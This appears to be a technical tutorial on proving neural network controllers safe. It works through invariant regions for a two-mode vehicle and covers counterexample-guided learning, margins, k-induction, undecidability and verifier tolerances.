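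Real networks have many more pieces. For a mobile robot with two state variables, widening the controller's two hidden layers from 16 to 256 neurons raised the number of pieces from 125 to 1,835 and the verification time from 28 s to 76 minutes. For a chain of wagons whose controller had only eight neurons per layer, going from two to eight state variables raised the number of pieces from 37 to 8,120 and the time from 6 s to 27 minutes.

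Candidate C leaves out some safe states. From (−1, 1.5), for example, the vehicle goes to (0.5, 0.5), (1, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.25), and then settles. Polygons usually leave out some safe states. *Finite-Time Computation of Polyhedral Input-Saturated Output-Admissible Sets* (2023) notes that when a system's commands are clipped, the largest possible region is generally not convex, so a convex polygon can only approximate it from inside.

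### Why a valid region still needs a margin

Candidate C is invariant but has no margin. The state (0, 1) goes to (1, 0), which lies exactly on the limits for p and p + v. If a gust added 0.01 to the position during that step, the vehicle would be unsafe. A delta-complete solver might also reject the candidate, because a tiny perturbation is enough to violate the limits.

**Candidate D** is |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 0.9 and |p + v| ≤ 0.95. In normal mode, the next position is p + v, so its size is at most 0.95. The other two bounds depend on the piece:

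- Where the network does not clip, v′ = −(p + v)/2 and p′ + v′ = (p + v)/2. Neither exceeds 0.475 in size.
- Where the network outputs −1, p + 3v is at least 2. Subtracting p + v ≤ 0.95 leaves 2v ≥ 1.05, so v is at least 0.525. The next velocity, v − 1, therefore lies between −0.475 and −0.1. The sum p′ + v′ is (p + v) + v − 1, which is at most 0.95 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.85. It is also positive, because p + 2v is at least 2 − v.

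The third piece follows by reversing signs. The margins are 0.05 for p, 0.425 for v and 0.1 for p + v.

A learner can also impose a margin from the start. *Counterexample-guided computation of polyhedral Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems* (Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) applies this approach to a system that spirals inward in one mode and slowly outward in the other. The learner searches for a function with polygonal level sets that falls along every trajectory. It requires the function to fall with a margin at the sampled states, while the verifier checks only that it falls. With a margin of 0.05, the loop succeeded after 27 steps.

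The slack also guarantees that the loop ends. A candidate that satisfies the stricter condition at a sampled state satisfies the plain condition at every nearby state in the same mode. The next counterexample must therefore lie at least a minimum distance from the earlier ones, and only finitely many states spaced that far apart can fit. With the settings used here, this limits the loop to roughly 3,000 steps, about a hundred times as many as it needed.

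Requiring too much slack makes the search fail. With a slack of 0.1, the learner had no candidates left after 20 steps, even though the first run had found a valid function.

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, also make training stricter than verification. They train an invertible neural network to change the system's coordinates until a chosen box becomes invariant, because a highly nonlinear system is unlikely to have a box-shaped invariant region in its original coordinates. This vehicle has no such region, since at the corner with the highest position and velocity, the next position is higher still. Training penalises states in the box if their next few steps leave a slightly smaller box, whereas the verifier checks only that one step from the full box stays inside it. The method found proven invariant regions for all 45 systems tested.

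### Adding the degraded mode

The change to the degraded mode, like the road turning wet, can happen at any step and leaves p and v unchanged, so every state in the normal region must also be in the degraded region. The simplest choice is a single region that is invariant in both modes. *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time linear systems* (2019) uses this kind of definition for systems that can switch freely, requiring that every state in the region stay in the region under every mode. This requirement is stricter than necessary for an actuator that never recovers, but the resulting proof also covers one that recovers and fails again.

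Candidate D fails this test. At (0.05, 0.9), z is −1.375, so the network outputs −1, but the worn actuator delivers only −0.5. The next state is (0.95, 0.4), and the position after that is 1.35, which is unsafe. No command at (0.95, 0.4) can prevent this, because the next position depends only on the current position and velocity.

We can trace the state (0.05, 0.9) backward to look for a path from the initial set. It has only one predecessor in each mode, (−1.85, 1.9) in normal mode and (−1.35, 1.4) in degraded mode. Both are unsafe, so no trip that has been safe so far can reach (0.05, 0.9). *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) automates this kind of search by computing approximate predecessor sets, and one of its examples is a double integrator with a ReLU controller.

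The backward trace doesn't rule out a trip that was already unsafe. To do that, we work forward from the initial set:

1. At an initial state, |z| is at most 0.6, so the worn actuator clips the command only when |z| is between 0.5 and 0.6.
2. If it clips the command to −0.5, then p + 3v is above 1. Since p is at most 0.3, v is between 0.233 and 0.3, and the next velocity is between −0.267 and −0.2. If it doesn't clip, the next velocity is −(p + v)/2, which is at most 0.3 in size.
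3. After a clipped first step, the position is between 0.4 and 0.6. With the velocities from the second step, z is then between 0 and 0.2, so the actuator does not clip again. After an unclipped step, z is a quarter of the position, at most 0.15 in size, so the actuator doesn't clip then either.
4. From then on, both modes behave alike, and the speed stays below 0.3 as the vehicle settles.

The same argument with the signs reversed covers a first command clipped to 0.5. If the degraded mode begins later, the vehicle has already taken an unclipped step, and the change of mode has no effect. The speed therefore never exceeds 0.3 in either mode. This means the vehicle can't reach (0.05, 0.9), so the error is in the region and the controller needs no repair.

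This calculation also shows that |p| never exceeds 0.6, so it proves the vehicle safe without an invariant region. The calculation is short only because the initial set is small and the actuator clips at most once. An invariant region covers many more starting states.

### Choosing the new bound

The counterexample shows that the learner must exclude (0.05, 0.9), but not how far to lower the limit on v. A limit of |v| ≤ 0.89 would exclude that state but leave almost the same failure at (0.06, 0.89).

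A box of failing states, like those Zhou and Tripakis use to refute candidates, gives a stronger constraint. All states with positions from −0.05 to 0.05 and velocities from 0.8 to 0.9 lie in candidate D. Throughout this box z is at most −1.175, so the worn actuator always delivers −0.5. Two steps later the position is p + 2v − 0.5, which is between 1.05 and 1.35. Every state in the box is therefore a negative example, so a limit on |v| of 0.8 is still too high.

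Let c be the new limit on |v|, with |p + v| ≤ 0.95 kept as before. The formulas for the next state give the exact range for c. An unclipped command can produce a speed of 0.95/2 = 0.475, so c must be at least 0.475. A command clipped to −0.5 gives p′ + v′ = (p + v) + v − 0.5, which can reach 0.95 + c − 0.5. This is at most 0.95 only if c is at most 0.5. Any c between 0.475 and 0.5 works.

### Proving the final region

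**Candidate E** is the region where |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 0.48 and |p + v| ≤ 0.95. It contains the initial set, where |p + v| is at most 0.6, and it excludes every unsafe state. We must still prove that no step in either mode leaves the region.

The next position is p + v, which is at most 0.95 in size, so the bound on p holds in both modes.

In normal mode, the network never clips inside E. Clipping to −1 requires p + 3v to exceed 2, but p + 3v = (p + v) + 2v is at most 0.95 + 0.96 = 1.91. Every command therefore comes from the middle piece, and both |v′| and |p′ + v′| are at most 0.475.

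In degraded mode, the same bounds hold wherever the actuator does not clip. Where it clips the command to −0.5, p + 3v is at least 1. Subtracting p + v ≤ 0.95 leaves 2v ≥ 0.05, so v is at least 0.025. This gives two results:

- v′ = v − 0.5 lies between −0.475 and −0.02.
- p′ + v′ = (p + v) + v − 0.5 is at most 0.95 + 0.48 − 0.5 = 0.93. It is also at least 0.02, because p + 2v is at least 1 − v.

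Reversing all signs covers commands clipped to 0.5, and the proof is complete.

Each line of the proof adds together inequalities already known to hold. *A Novel Unified Approach to Invariance for a Dynamical System* (2014) uses the Farkas lemma to derive a general test of this kind for polyhedra under linear steps. By this lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has a solution and implies another linear inequality, then a weighted sum of the set, with nonnegative weights, proves it. A linear program can find the weights, so a computer can construct this kind of proof for each linear piece.

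The margins are the gaps between the limits and the worst values after one step:

| Quantity | Limit | Worst value after a step | Margin | State that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of p | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | (0.95, 0), either mode |
| Size of v | 0.48 | 0.475 | 0.005 | (0.95, 0), either mode |
| Size of p + v | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | (0.47, 0.48), degraded mode |

The following table lists the whole run. "Within 1" means between −1 and 1.

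| Candidate | Counterexample | Diagnosis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: p within 1 | (1, 1) goes to (2, 0) | Region at fault, since the state is unreachable and leads to an unsafe one | Add p + v within 1 |
| B: p and p + v within 1 | (−1, 2) goes to (1, 1) | Region at fault, since the state is unreachable and leads to a known negative one | Add v within 1 |
| C: p, v and p + v within 1 | None in normal mode | Invariant in normal mode, but (0, 1) goes to (1, 0), so there is no margin | Tighten v to 0.9 and p + v to 0.95 |
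| D: p within 1, v within 0.9, p + v within 0.95 | (0.05, 0.9) goes to (0.95, 0.4) in degraded mode | Region at fault, since the state is unreachable and leads to an unsafe one | Tighten v to 0.48 |
| E: p within 1, v within 0.48, p + v within 0.95 | None in either mode | Invariant in both modes | None |

Covering the degraded mode reduces the region's area in the position-velocity plane from 2.70 (candidate D) to 1.64 (candidate E), which is still 4.6 times the area of the initial set.

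The limit of 0.48 leaves a velocity margin of only 0.005, so small that a crude interval check would reject candidate E even though it is valid. A limit of 0.4875 would give v and p + v equal margins of 0.0125. Tightening the bound on p + v as well, so that |v| ≤ 0.4 and |p + v| ≤ 0.6, raises both margins to 0.1, the largest possible for bounds of this form that contain the initial set. But this region has an area of only 0.96, so it covers fewer starting states.

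## When no invariant region is found

The loop may end without an invariant region, or run for days without finding one, for any of four reasons. The controller may be unsafe. An invariant region may exist but have a shape that the template cannot express. The template may contain an invariant region that the learner never finds. It may also be impossible for any controller to meet the requirements. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, retraining a safe controller does not help if the template is too small.

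| Cause | Sign | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller | Counterexamples lead to crashes from the initial set | Follow the stored steps forward, and run the falsifier again | Repair or retrain the controller |
| Template too small | No candidate fits the examples, though no trip from the initial set crashes | Fit the same examples with a richer template | Enlarge the template, change coordinates or weaken the step condition |
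| Learner stuck | The loss stalls, old failures return, or corrections keep shrinking | Fit the same examples again from new starting weights | Add margins, choose central candidates or penalise whole sets |
| Requirements too strict | Failures gather at the edge of the initial set, at the largest disturbance or just after a mode switch | Replace the network with a free choice of command | Reduce the initial set, the disturbance or the permitted switches, or improve the hardware |

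The stored examples can often show, without any new simulation, whether the search failed because the controller is unsafe or because the template is too small. If a chain of stored steps leads from a positive example to a negative one, the controller is unsafe. Otherwise, the positive examples and all the states that such chains reach from them form a set that agrees with all the data. In that case, as far as the data show, the problem is in the template or the learner, but the controller may still crash on a path that nobody has simulated.

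### A template with no answer in it

The two-mode vehicle from the worked run shows that a template may contain no suitable invariant region even when the system is safe. Suppose the learner may propose only boxes, each given by a range of positions p and a range of velocities v. The vehicle's next position is p + v, so if a box includes a positive velocity, a vehicle at its right edge with that velocity leaves the box. If it includes a negative velocity, the vehicle can leave from the left edge in the same way. The only remaining boxes allow just zero velocity, and they can't contain the initial set, where speeds go up to 0.3.

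The command plays no part in this argument, because it affects the position only one step later. Retraining the controller therefore can't help.

A learner can discover this by itself. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, give an algorithm that finds the smallest boxes consistent with a set of examples. It starts with the smallest permitted box. Whenever a stored step leads from inside the box to a state outside, it enlarges the box just enough to include that state. For the vehicle in normal mode, three steps settle the matter:

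- (0.3, 0.3) goes to (0.6, −0.3), so the box must extend to position 0.6.
- The box now contains (0.6, 0.3), which goes to (0.9, −0.45), so it must extend to 0.9.
- The box now contains (0.9, 0.3), which goes to position 1.2, and that is unsafe.

Every enlargement was necessary, so an empty result proves that no box meets the requirements. It doesn't prove that the vehicle is unsafe, since the vehicle never reaches (0.6, 0.3) from the initial set. The box had to include that state only because a box contains every combination of the values in its coordinate ranges.

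Changing coordinates may remove the need for a richer template. The worked run also produced the region |v| ≤ 0.4 and |p + v| ≤ 0.6, which is invariant in both modes and is a box in the variables p + v and v. An engineer could keep the box learner and change only its input variables.

### A learner that never arrives

Training on individual counterexamples can bring back violations that were fixed earlier. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, describe a "whack-a-mole" problem, where fixing some samples breaks others. The sign of this is a new counterexample close to one from many rounds ago. If the learner has kept all the old examples and still can't satisfy them together, it may be in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss. Retraining from several random starts is a simple test.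 If one start succeeds, the template was large enough.

Chung and Kousik instead train on a whole set of states. They compute the exact set of states the system can reach in one step under a ReLU controller, then measure how much the starting set would have to shrink for all its successors to avoid forbidden areas. Training reduces this shrinkage until a mixed-integer program confirms that the full set is safe. In one test, they fixed a nonconvex region for a double integrator and trained a three-neuron controller to keep the system inside it, which took 625 steps and 12.6 s.

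The method is still quite sensitive to training choices. Training failed to produce a safe result when the learning rate was too high or when plain gradient descent replaced the Adam optimiser. Shrinking the wrong part of the set's description left training without a useful gradient. A stalled loss on a problem this small is therefore weak evidence about whether an invariant region exists.

The learner can also keep making smaller and smaller corrections forever. In the worked run, with |p + v| ≤ 0.95, any speed limit from 0.475 to 0.5 gives an invariant region. Suppose the learner starts with a limit of 0.9. The failing states have speeds between 0.5 and the current limit, and the verifier returns one from the middle of that range. If the learner lowers the limit just enough to exclude that state each time, the limits are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.55, 0.525 and so on. Each correction is half the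 previous one, and the limit never reaches 0.5.

The learner can avoid this by picking the middle of the remaining range, as in the earlier search for the coefficient c. The initial set requires a limit of at least 0.3, so the learner starts with 0.6. That limit fails, as do 0.425 and 0.5125, and the fourth, 0.491, passes.

The search can also fail simply because the examples conflict. A rounding error in the simulator can put a successor state on the wrong side of a boundary, and steps stored before the controller was repaired may describe its old behavior. Users can check for this by removing examples until the rest no longer conflict, then simulating the removed ones again at higher precision.

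### Requirements that no controller could meet

Excessive requirements also produce real crashes, so they are easy to mistake for a bad controller. The vehicle can show three versions of the problem:

- **Initial set.** If the vehicle may start at (0.8, 0.3), its next position is 1.1 whatever the network commands.
- **Disturbance.** Suppose a gust can add up to 0.6 to the velocity at each step. The worn actuator can cancel only 0.5, so under a steady gust the velocity rises by at least 0.1 per step until the vehicle leaves the track.
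- **Mode switch.** If the actuator may fail completely, a vehicle at (0.3, 0.3) drifts to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2.

The test replaces the network with a solver. For each crash, the solver takes the same start, gusts and mode switches and searches for any sequence of permitted commands that avoids the unsafe set. For this vehicle, the search is a small linear program. The solver is given every gust in advance, so if it finds no such sequence, no controller could have avoided the crash. If it finds one, the crash doesn't show that the requirements are impossible to meet, although a real controller might still fail because it won't have that information.

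A region fixed in advance may also be one that no controller can make invariant. Chung and Kousik note that such sets exist, and that for general dynamics it is unclear how to construct a set that some controller can make invariant.

To find which requirement is causing the failure, an engineer can weaken them all until the learning loop finds an invariant region, then restore them one at a time. The proof covers only the requirements used in the successful run, so the stated result should list every requirement that was left weakened.

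### What undecidability rules out

Safety over unlimited time is undecidable for many classes of systems, so no algorithm can terminate with the right answer for every system in such a class, and no diagnostic procedure can always succeed. Reachability is undecidable even for hybrid systems with linear dynamics in each mode.

In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues prove that, even for simple systems, no algorithm can always determine whether the system reaches its goal while avoiding the unsafe set. Their controllers compare one state variable at a time with a constant and then issue a fixed command. In the simplest plant they study, that command alone determines how fast each variable changes. Such a controller can still simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. Safety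 alone is also undecidable, because the halting states can be treated as unsafe.

With a time limit, the problem becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

Undecidability also limits templates. Some safe systems of this simple kind have no invariant region made of finitely many polyhedra with rational coefficients, however many polyhedra the template allows. If every safe system had such a region, one program could list all the candidates and check them in turn, while another checked all trajectories over longer and longer horizons for a violation. One of the two would eventually succeed, so together they would decide safety, which is impossible.

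Schilling and colleagues proved that a five-node decision tree keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. The proof worked because their enclosures of the reachable states stopped growing. A preliminary attempt on the harder task, where the pole starts hanging down, did not succeed.

### When a certificate must exist

Converse theorems prove that a safe system has a barrier certificate. For a system that moves in steps, this needs no further assumptions. To see why, let B be 0 at every state the system can reach and 1 everywhere else. Initial states are reachable, unsafe states are not, and a step from a reachable state leads to another reachable state, so B meets all three conditions. Several works use this result, including *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026), which gives the existence of a certificate as a necessary and sufficient condition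 for safety.

This certificate is useless in practice, because writing it down requires knowing the reachable set. The theorem doesn't conflict with undecidability, because it puts no limit on the form of B. A safe system always has a certificate, but it may not have one that any template can express or any verifier can check.

Alavi and colleagues give a second version for systems whose commands have not yet been chosen. Such a system has a control certificate exactly when some choice of commands keeps it safe. If the requirements are so strict that no choice of commands can meet them, no template will yield a control certificate.

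Continuous time is harder because B must have a gradient. *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (Ratschan, 2017) proves that every robustly safe differential equation has a barrier certificate, and constructs one from the states reachable within a finite time. Roughly, a system is robustly safe if it stays safe when its dynamics change slightly. Earlier theorems, by Prajna and Rantzer and by Wisniewski and Sloth, relied on other technical conditions or used robustness in a similar way.

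A plant whose state never changes shows why some slack is necessary. It is safe if it starts in a safe state, but it can't satisfy the strict flow condition, which requires B to decrease everywhere on the boundary, because B never changes either. The system is also not robustly safe, since a constant drift, however slow, would eventually carry it into the unsafe set.

Less is known about systems with disturbances. *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) treats systems whose velocity may be any member of a set, and shows that some safe ones have no barrier function with the properties that earlier work assumed. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) widens the class of systems proven to have a control barrier function, but gives an example that its theorem doesn't cover and leaves the general question open.

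A failed search for a smooth certificate doesn't show that a continuous system is unsafe. If the system is robustly safe, such a certificate exists, but the theorems that guarantee this don't bound the polynomial degree or network size needed to express it.

### How many counterexamples a learner may need

Even when the template contains an answer, the kind of counterexample can affect whether a loop finds it. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, asked whether a better choice of counterexamples would let a loop solve more problems. Their fuller analysis, *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), compares three kinds for infinite families of candidates:

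| Counterexample | Learner with unlimited memory | Learner with limited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Any failing example | Baseline | Baseline |
| The smallest failing example | Solves the same families | Solves the same families |
| A failing example no larger than the positive examples seen so far | Solves fewer families | Solves some that the baseline can't, and misses others |

According to the theorem, the best possible learner can solve no more problems with smallest counterexamples than with ordinary ones, though smallest counterexamples may still save many rounds. This is surprising because, in the speed-limit example, a verifier that returned the slowest failing state would have ended the endless corrections almost at once. But a learner that picks the middle of the range succeeds there with ordinary counterexamples. The theorem concerns programs with discrete examples, so it is only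 a guide for a plant with continuous states.

When the family of candidates is finite, the loop must terminate, but it can take a long time. Jha and Seshia prove that the number of counterexamples is bounded below by the teaching dimension, which is the number of examples a helpful teacher needs to single out the hardest candidate in the family. For a speed limit with three decimal places, two examples are enough, one just inside the limit and one just outside. A region made of any combination of 1,000 grid cells needs 1,000. The bound applies when only one candidate is correct. A safe system usually has many invariant regions, so the loop may need fewer counterexamples.

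*Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (Feldman, Immerman and colleagues, 2019) proves a stronger limit for programs whose variables are all true or false. The learner can't read the program and can only ask whether a step from one set of states always ends in another set. Some programs with short invariants require exponentially many such questions, even if the learner has unlimited computing power. Generalising better from the answers doesn't remove this limit, because the answers contain too little information.

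A basic learning loop checks only whether one step from a candidate set stays in that set. For some programs, every learner restricted to these checks and their counterexamples needs exponentially many checks, while a learner that can check whether one step from one set lands in a different set needs only polynomially many.

One of their examples shows why the richer questions help. A program stores a number in n bits, starts at zero and adds an even number at each step. A separate setting, fixed from the start, determines which bit counts as the lowest. The bits must never all be ones, and they never are, because the number stays even. A learner that excludes one bad state at a time has to remove every odd number under every setting, which is about 6 × 10²⁰ states with 64 bits.

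The better learner starts with a full description of one bad state and drops details one by one. It drops a detail only if no state reachable in at most one step from the start fits the shorter description. The final description keeps only the setting and the lowest bit, which is 1, so a single exclusion removes all the odd numbers for that setting. Learning the whole invariant takes about n² questions for n bits, or roughly 4,100 for 64 bits.

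These are worst-case results about Boolean programs, and an engineer usually knows much more than the learner in those results. The engineer has the plant's equations and can use simulations and backward traces to find which states the system can reach. The results also don't contradict the termination bounds for cutting planes, which cover templates with a fixed number of coefficients and linear constraints. The worst-case results do suggest asking the verifier about sets other than the candidate, for instance whether the system can reach a suspicious box in one step from the initial set.

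### Letting the system leave and return

No box worked for the vehicle because an invariant region must contain the system's state at every step. k-induction relaxes this requirement. The state may leave the set for a few steps, provided it avoids the unsafe set in the meantime and is back inside after k steps. The proof then covers k steps at a time.

The vehicle's initial set already satisfies this weaker condition. In normal mode, one step from |p| ≤ 0.3 and |v| ≤ 0.3 leads to a new position p′ with |p′| ≤ 0.6 and a velocity of −p′/2. The next step halves both, so after two steps |p| ≤ 0.3 and |v| ≤ 0.15. In degraded mode, two steps are not always enough, since (0.3, 0.3) goes to (0.6, −0.2) and then (0.4, −0.2). After three steps, the vehicle is always back in the initial set, with |p| ≤ 0.2 and |v| ≤ 0.1, even if the mode changes during those steps. It never gets further than 0.6 from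 the target, so k = 3 is enough to prove it safe for unlimited time.

The proof still implies an ordinary invariant region, made up of the box and all the states the vehicle visits before returning to it. In normal mode, this region is the box plus a line segment from (−0.6, 0.3) to (0.6, −0.3). That shape would be awkward for a learner to propose, and k-induction removes the need to describe the segment.

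Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use a version with a function B and a constant ε that limits how far B may rise in one step:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
- B(x) > (k − 1)ε for every unsafe state.
- One step raises B by at most ε, wherever B(x) ≤ (k − 1)ε.
- k steps together do not raise B, wherever B(x) ≤ 0.

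Starting from zero or below, B can rise at most k − 1 times before it must return to zero or below. It therefore never exceeds (k − 1)ε, and the system stays safe. For k = 2, the third condition must hold only where B(x) ≤ 0. The function B = max(|p|, |v|) − 0.3 then satisfies the conditions for the vehicle in normal mode with ε = 0.3.

Wooding and colleagues trained a certificate with four hidden neurons for k = 2 on a two-variable system with strongly nonlinear dynamics. The first candidate failed, and the second passed after retraining on 20 points near the counterexample. The solver dReal then found a state where the same function breaks the ordinary conditions. This shows that more functions satisfy the weaker conditions, though another function might have met the ordinary ones. A polynomial system with k = 3 took seven rounds.

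The check is harder because the verifier has to follow the network through k steps, and the number of possible combinations of linear pieces multiplies with each step. The vehicle's network has three pieces, which gives up to 27 combinations over three steps, while a network with 1,000 pieces has up to a billion.

### Several regions in place of one

Another way to relax the requirement is to use a sequence of regions. The first contains the initial set, each step takes the system from one region to the next, and only the last has to be invariant. No region may contain an unsafe state. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses interpolation, a related idea from software verification, to develop certificates made of several functions. It finds that these certificates and k-induction have different advantages, and combines them.

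A sequence of boxes can't prove the vehicle safe, because the last box would have to contain it at every step and no box can, but k-induction succeeds with a single box. The reverse happens in a system that starts between 0 and 1, jumps to between 5 and 6 in its first step and stays there, where everything between 2 and 3 is unsafe. Any interval that contains the initial set and avoids the unsafe set excludes the states between 5 and 6, so the system never returns to it and k-induction fails with intervals. A sequence of two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 5 to 6, proves this system safe.

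### Splitting the task into modes

For a long task, it may be better to split the controller as well as the proof. Ivanov and colleagues did this for a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by laser distance measurements. They built tracks from straights and from left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. Single networks with two layers of 64, 128 or 256 neurons never completed a lap of a test track. Separate networks for the 90- and 120-degree right turns, each with two layers of 64 neurons, trained quickly and reliably. Their mirror images handled the left turns, and the 90-degree network also drove the straights.

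Each segment has an entry region and an exit region, and the proof has two parts:

1. From every state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region within a limited time without touching a wall.
2. Every exit region lies inside the entry region of every segment that may follow.

Together, these cover any sequence of the five segments, so the length of the track no longer matters. Between the entry and the exit, the car may go anywhere that is safe. As in k-induction, the proof requires the car to be in a particular region only at certain moments, but here those moments depend on the track.

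Another set of networks recognises the next segment from the car's laser measurements. They sometimes misidentify it while the car is still far from a turn. The proof allows for such mistakes because it covers the complete controller, including these networks.

The learner used the box algorithm described above to find the regions. The entry region it found is small. The car must be between 0.75 and 0.83 m from the left wall of a track 1.5 m wide, with a heading within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. When the algorithm returned no boxes or the verification failed, Ivanov and colleagues changed the reward and retrained. They did this three or four times.

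Verification took far longer than one might expect from training such a small network. The controller issues ten commands per second, so it may detect a new segment up to a tenth of a second late. To allow for this, Ivanov and colleagues lengthened the entry region by 0.25 m and cut it into 1,000 pieces. They also ran the turns without this allowance, using 20 pieces. The table gives the average hours per piece.

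| Turn | With late switching, 1,000 pieces | Without, 20 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees right | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 90 degrees left | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| 120 degrees right | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| 120 degrees left | 11.4 | 2.9 |

With late switching (a delay of a tenth of a second), the proof for the four turns took about 36,500 hours of computation in total, about 175 times the 208 hours it took without the delay. On the 80-core machine used for the proof, the larger total would take about 19 days if each piece occupied one core.

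Straights can have any length above a minimum, so verifying the car for a fixed time can't cover them all. Ivanov and colleagues first looked for a region that the car never leaves, but a car at the region's right edge pointing slightly right drifts out before the network steers it back. They instead proved that the car enters a smaller set and keeps returning to it, while staying within safe limits and moving forward. Checking one such return took 0.04 hours, or less than three minutes.

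## When a valid region cannot be verified

A verifier can also reject a region that is invariant. Most verifiers work with bounds or tolerances, so they can fail to prove a true condition, and any of them can run out of time. The loop then discards a good candidate and moves to a worse one. The log should record the size of each violation and the state where it occurs, so that an engineer can catch these errors by recomputing the condition at that state. If the counterexample is real, the condition will still fail.

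### Bounds that are too loose

In the worked run, candidate E had |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 0.48 and |p + v| ≤ 0.95. In normal mode, the next value of p + v is (p + v) + v + u. A crude verifier bounds the three terms separately and gets 0.95 + 0.48 + 1 = 2.43, which is above the limit of 0.95. The true maximum is 0.475, because the network brakes when p + v and v are high, so no state reaches all three maxima at once.

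One repair is to split the region. Take p + v and v as coordinates and ignore the limit on p, which only adds states to check. The command is then −0.5(p + v) − v, since the network never clips here. Cutting both ranges into equal pieces gives these worst bounds over all the boxes:

| Pieces per range | Boxes | Bound on next p + v (limit 0.95) | Bound on next v (limit 0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.385 | 1.435 |
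| 2 | 4 | 1.430 | 0.955 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.953 | 0.715 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.714 | 0.595 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 0.490 | 0.483 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 0.482 | 0.479 |

Halving the width of the boxes halves the bound's excess over the true maximum, so the first two rows are enough to predict where the bound will end up. The first split lowers the bound on p + v by 0.955, and all later splits together will lower it by another 0.955, to 0.475. If the predicted value is above the limit, the condition probably fails.

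The bound on v needs far more boxes because its margin is only 0.005. Most of them are unnecessary, since the error in this bound depends only on the width of the velocity range. Cutting that range alone into 192 slices is enough. Regions with more margin need fewer slices:

| Region | Velocity margin | Slices |
|---|---|---|
| v within 0.48, p + v within 0.95 | 0.005 | 192 |
| v within 0.4875, p + v within 0.95 | 0.0125 | 78 |
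| v within 0.4, p + v within 0.6 | 0.1 | 8 |

If six variables all needed such fine slices, the last region would take about 260,000 boxes and the first about 50 trillion.

The other fix is to keep the relation between the command and the state. Substituting u = −0.5(p + v) − v before computing any bounds reduces (p + v) + v + u to 0.5(p + v), and the verifier can then prove the condition with a single box. Where a neuron can switch, the verifier can only bound the command between two linear functions, so the terms cancel only partly.

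Splitting a region into smaller pieces does not tighten every bound. If a ReLU neuron in the certificate can switch on or off within a piece, Vertovec and colleagues bound its slope between 0 and 1. This range stays the same however small the piece is, as long as the neuron still switches inside it. The slope of a tanh neuron changes smoothly, so its bounds tighten as the pieces shrink.

### Regions with more edges than variables

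A verifier can also fail to verify a valid region if it ignores how the region's constraints combine. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, consider a continuous-time version of the vehicle, with the command u = −2p − 3v and the hexagon where p, v and p + v all lie between −1 and 1. On the edge p = 1, the position changes at the rate v. If the verifier uses only the bound v ≤ 1, it cannot rule out that the vehicle leaves the hexagon there. But p + v ≤ 1 also holds on that edge, so v is at most 0 and the vehicle cannot leave through it.

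Their method treats p, v and p + v as three separate variables and uses the equation that links them to shrink each edge before computing bounds. The verifier can then recover the state by reading p directly, subtracting v from p + v, or mixing the two. These options agree at every real state but give different bounds. With a standard choice, the computed upper bound on the rate of p + v along the edge p + v = 1 is −4/3, which is looser than the true rate of −2 but still enough for the proof. The mix matters a lot in harder cases, and Harapanahalli and Coogan let the training program choose it.

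### Conditions that hold with no margin

Candidate C, also a hexagon, has no margin at (0, 1), because the next state from there is exactly on the limit for p + v. The solver dReal may therefore return a tiny box around (0, 1) as a false alarm. Reducing its tolerance, delta, does not help, because any positive delta is larger than a margin of zero.

This false alarm can make the loop repeat without progress. The learner stores the step from (0, 1) to (1, 0) as an implication, but both states already lie in candidate C, so the new example requires no change. The learner proposes C again, and the verifier returns the same state. The log shows this state round after round, with a violation that is zero or smaller than delta.

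Requiring a margin during training prevents this, as long as the margin is well above delta. When delta is one millionth, even candidate E's smallest margin is 5,000 times delta. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) warn that verification can stall if the margin is below the solver's tolerance, while a very large margin forces the controller to issue violent commands and can make training diverge. They used a margin parameter of 0.01 and a delta of 0.0001.

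The units also matter because delta is an absolute number. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a magnet holds up an iron ball, and the air gap may vary by only 0.0015 m either way. A tolerance of 0.0001 would be 7% of that. Hu and colleagues rescale every variable to run from −1 to 1, mainly to make training stable, but this also keeps the tolerance small compared with the region.

### The point where the system rests

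Some conditions have no margin at the equilibrium, the point where the system comes to rest. This problem arises when a function, such as a Lyapunov function, must decrease everywhere. A plain invariant region avoids it under continuous flow, because the flow condition applies only on the region's boundary and the equilibrium lies inside.

If a state x changes at the rate −x and V = x², then V changes at the rate −2x². This rate is zero at x = 0, so no box that contains zero can pass a test for a strictly negative rate. Boxes near zero are also hard to verify because V falls so slowly there, at a rate of only about a millionth when x = 0.0007. In the log, undecided boxes cluster around zero and keep shrinking.

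The usual remedy is to exclude a small ball around the equilibrium and run the solver on the rest. What then needs a separate proof depends on the claim:

- **Safety under continuous flow.** The ball must lie inside the region, away from its boundary. Nothing else is needed.
- **Safety in discrete steps.** Every step from the ball must land in the region. This is usually easy, since the ball is small and far from the edge.
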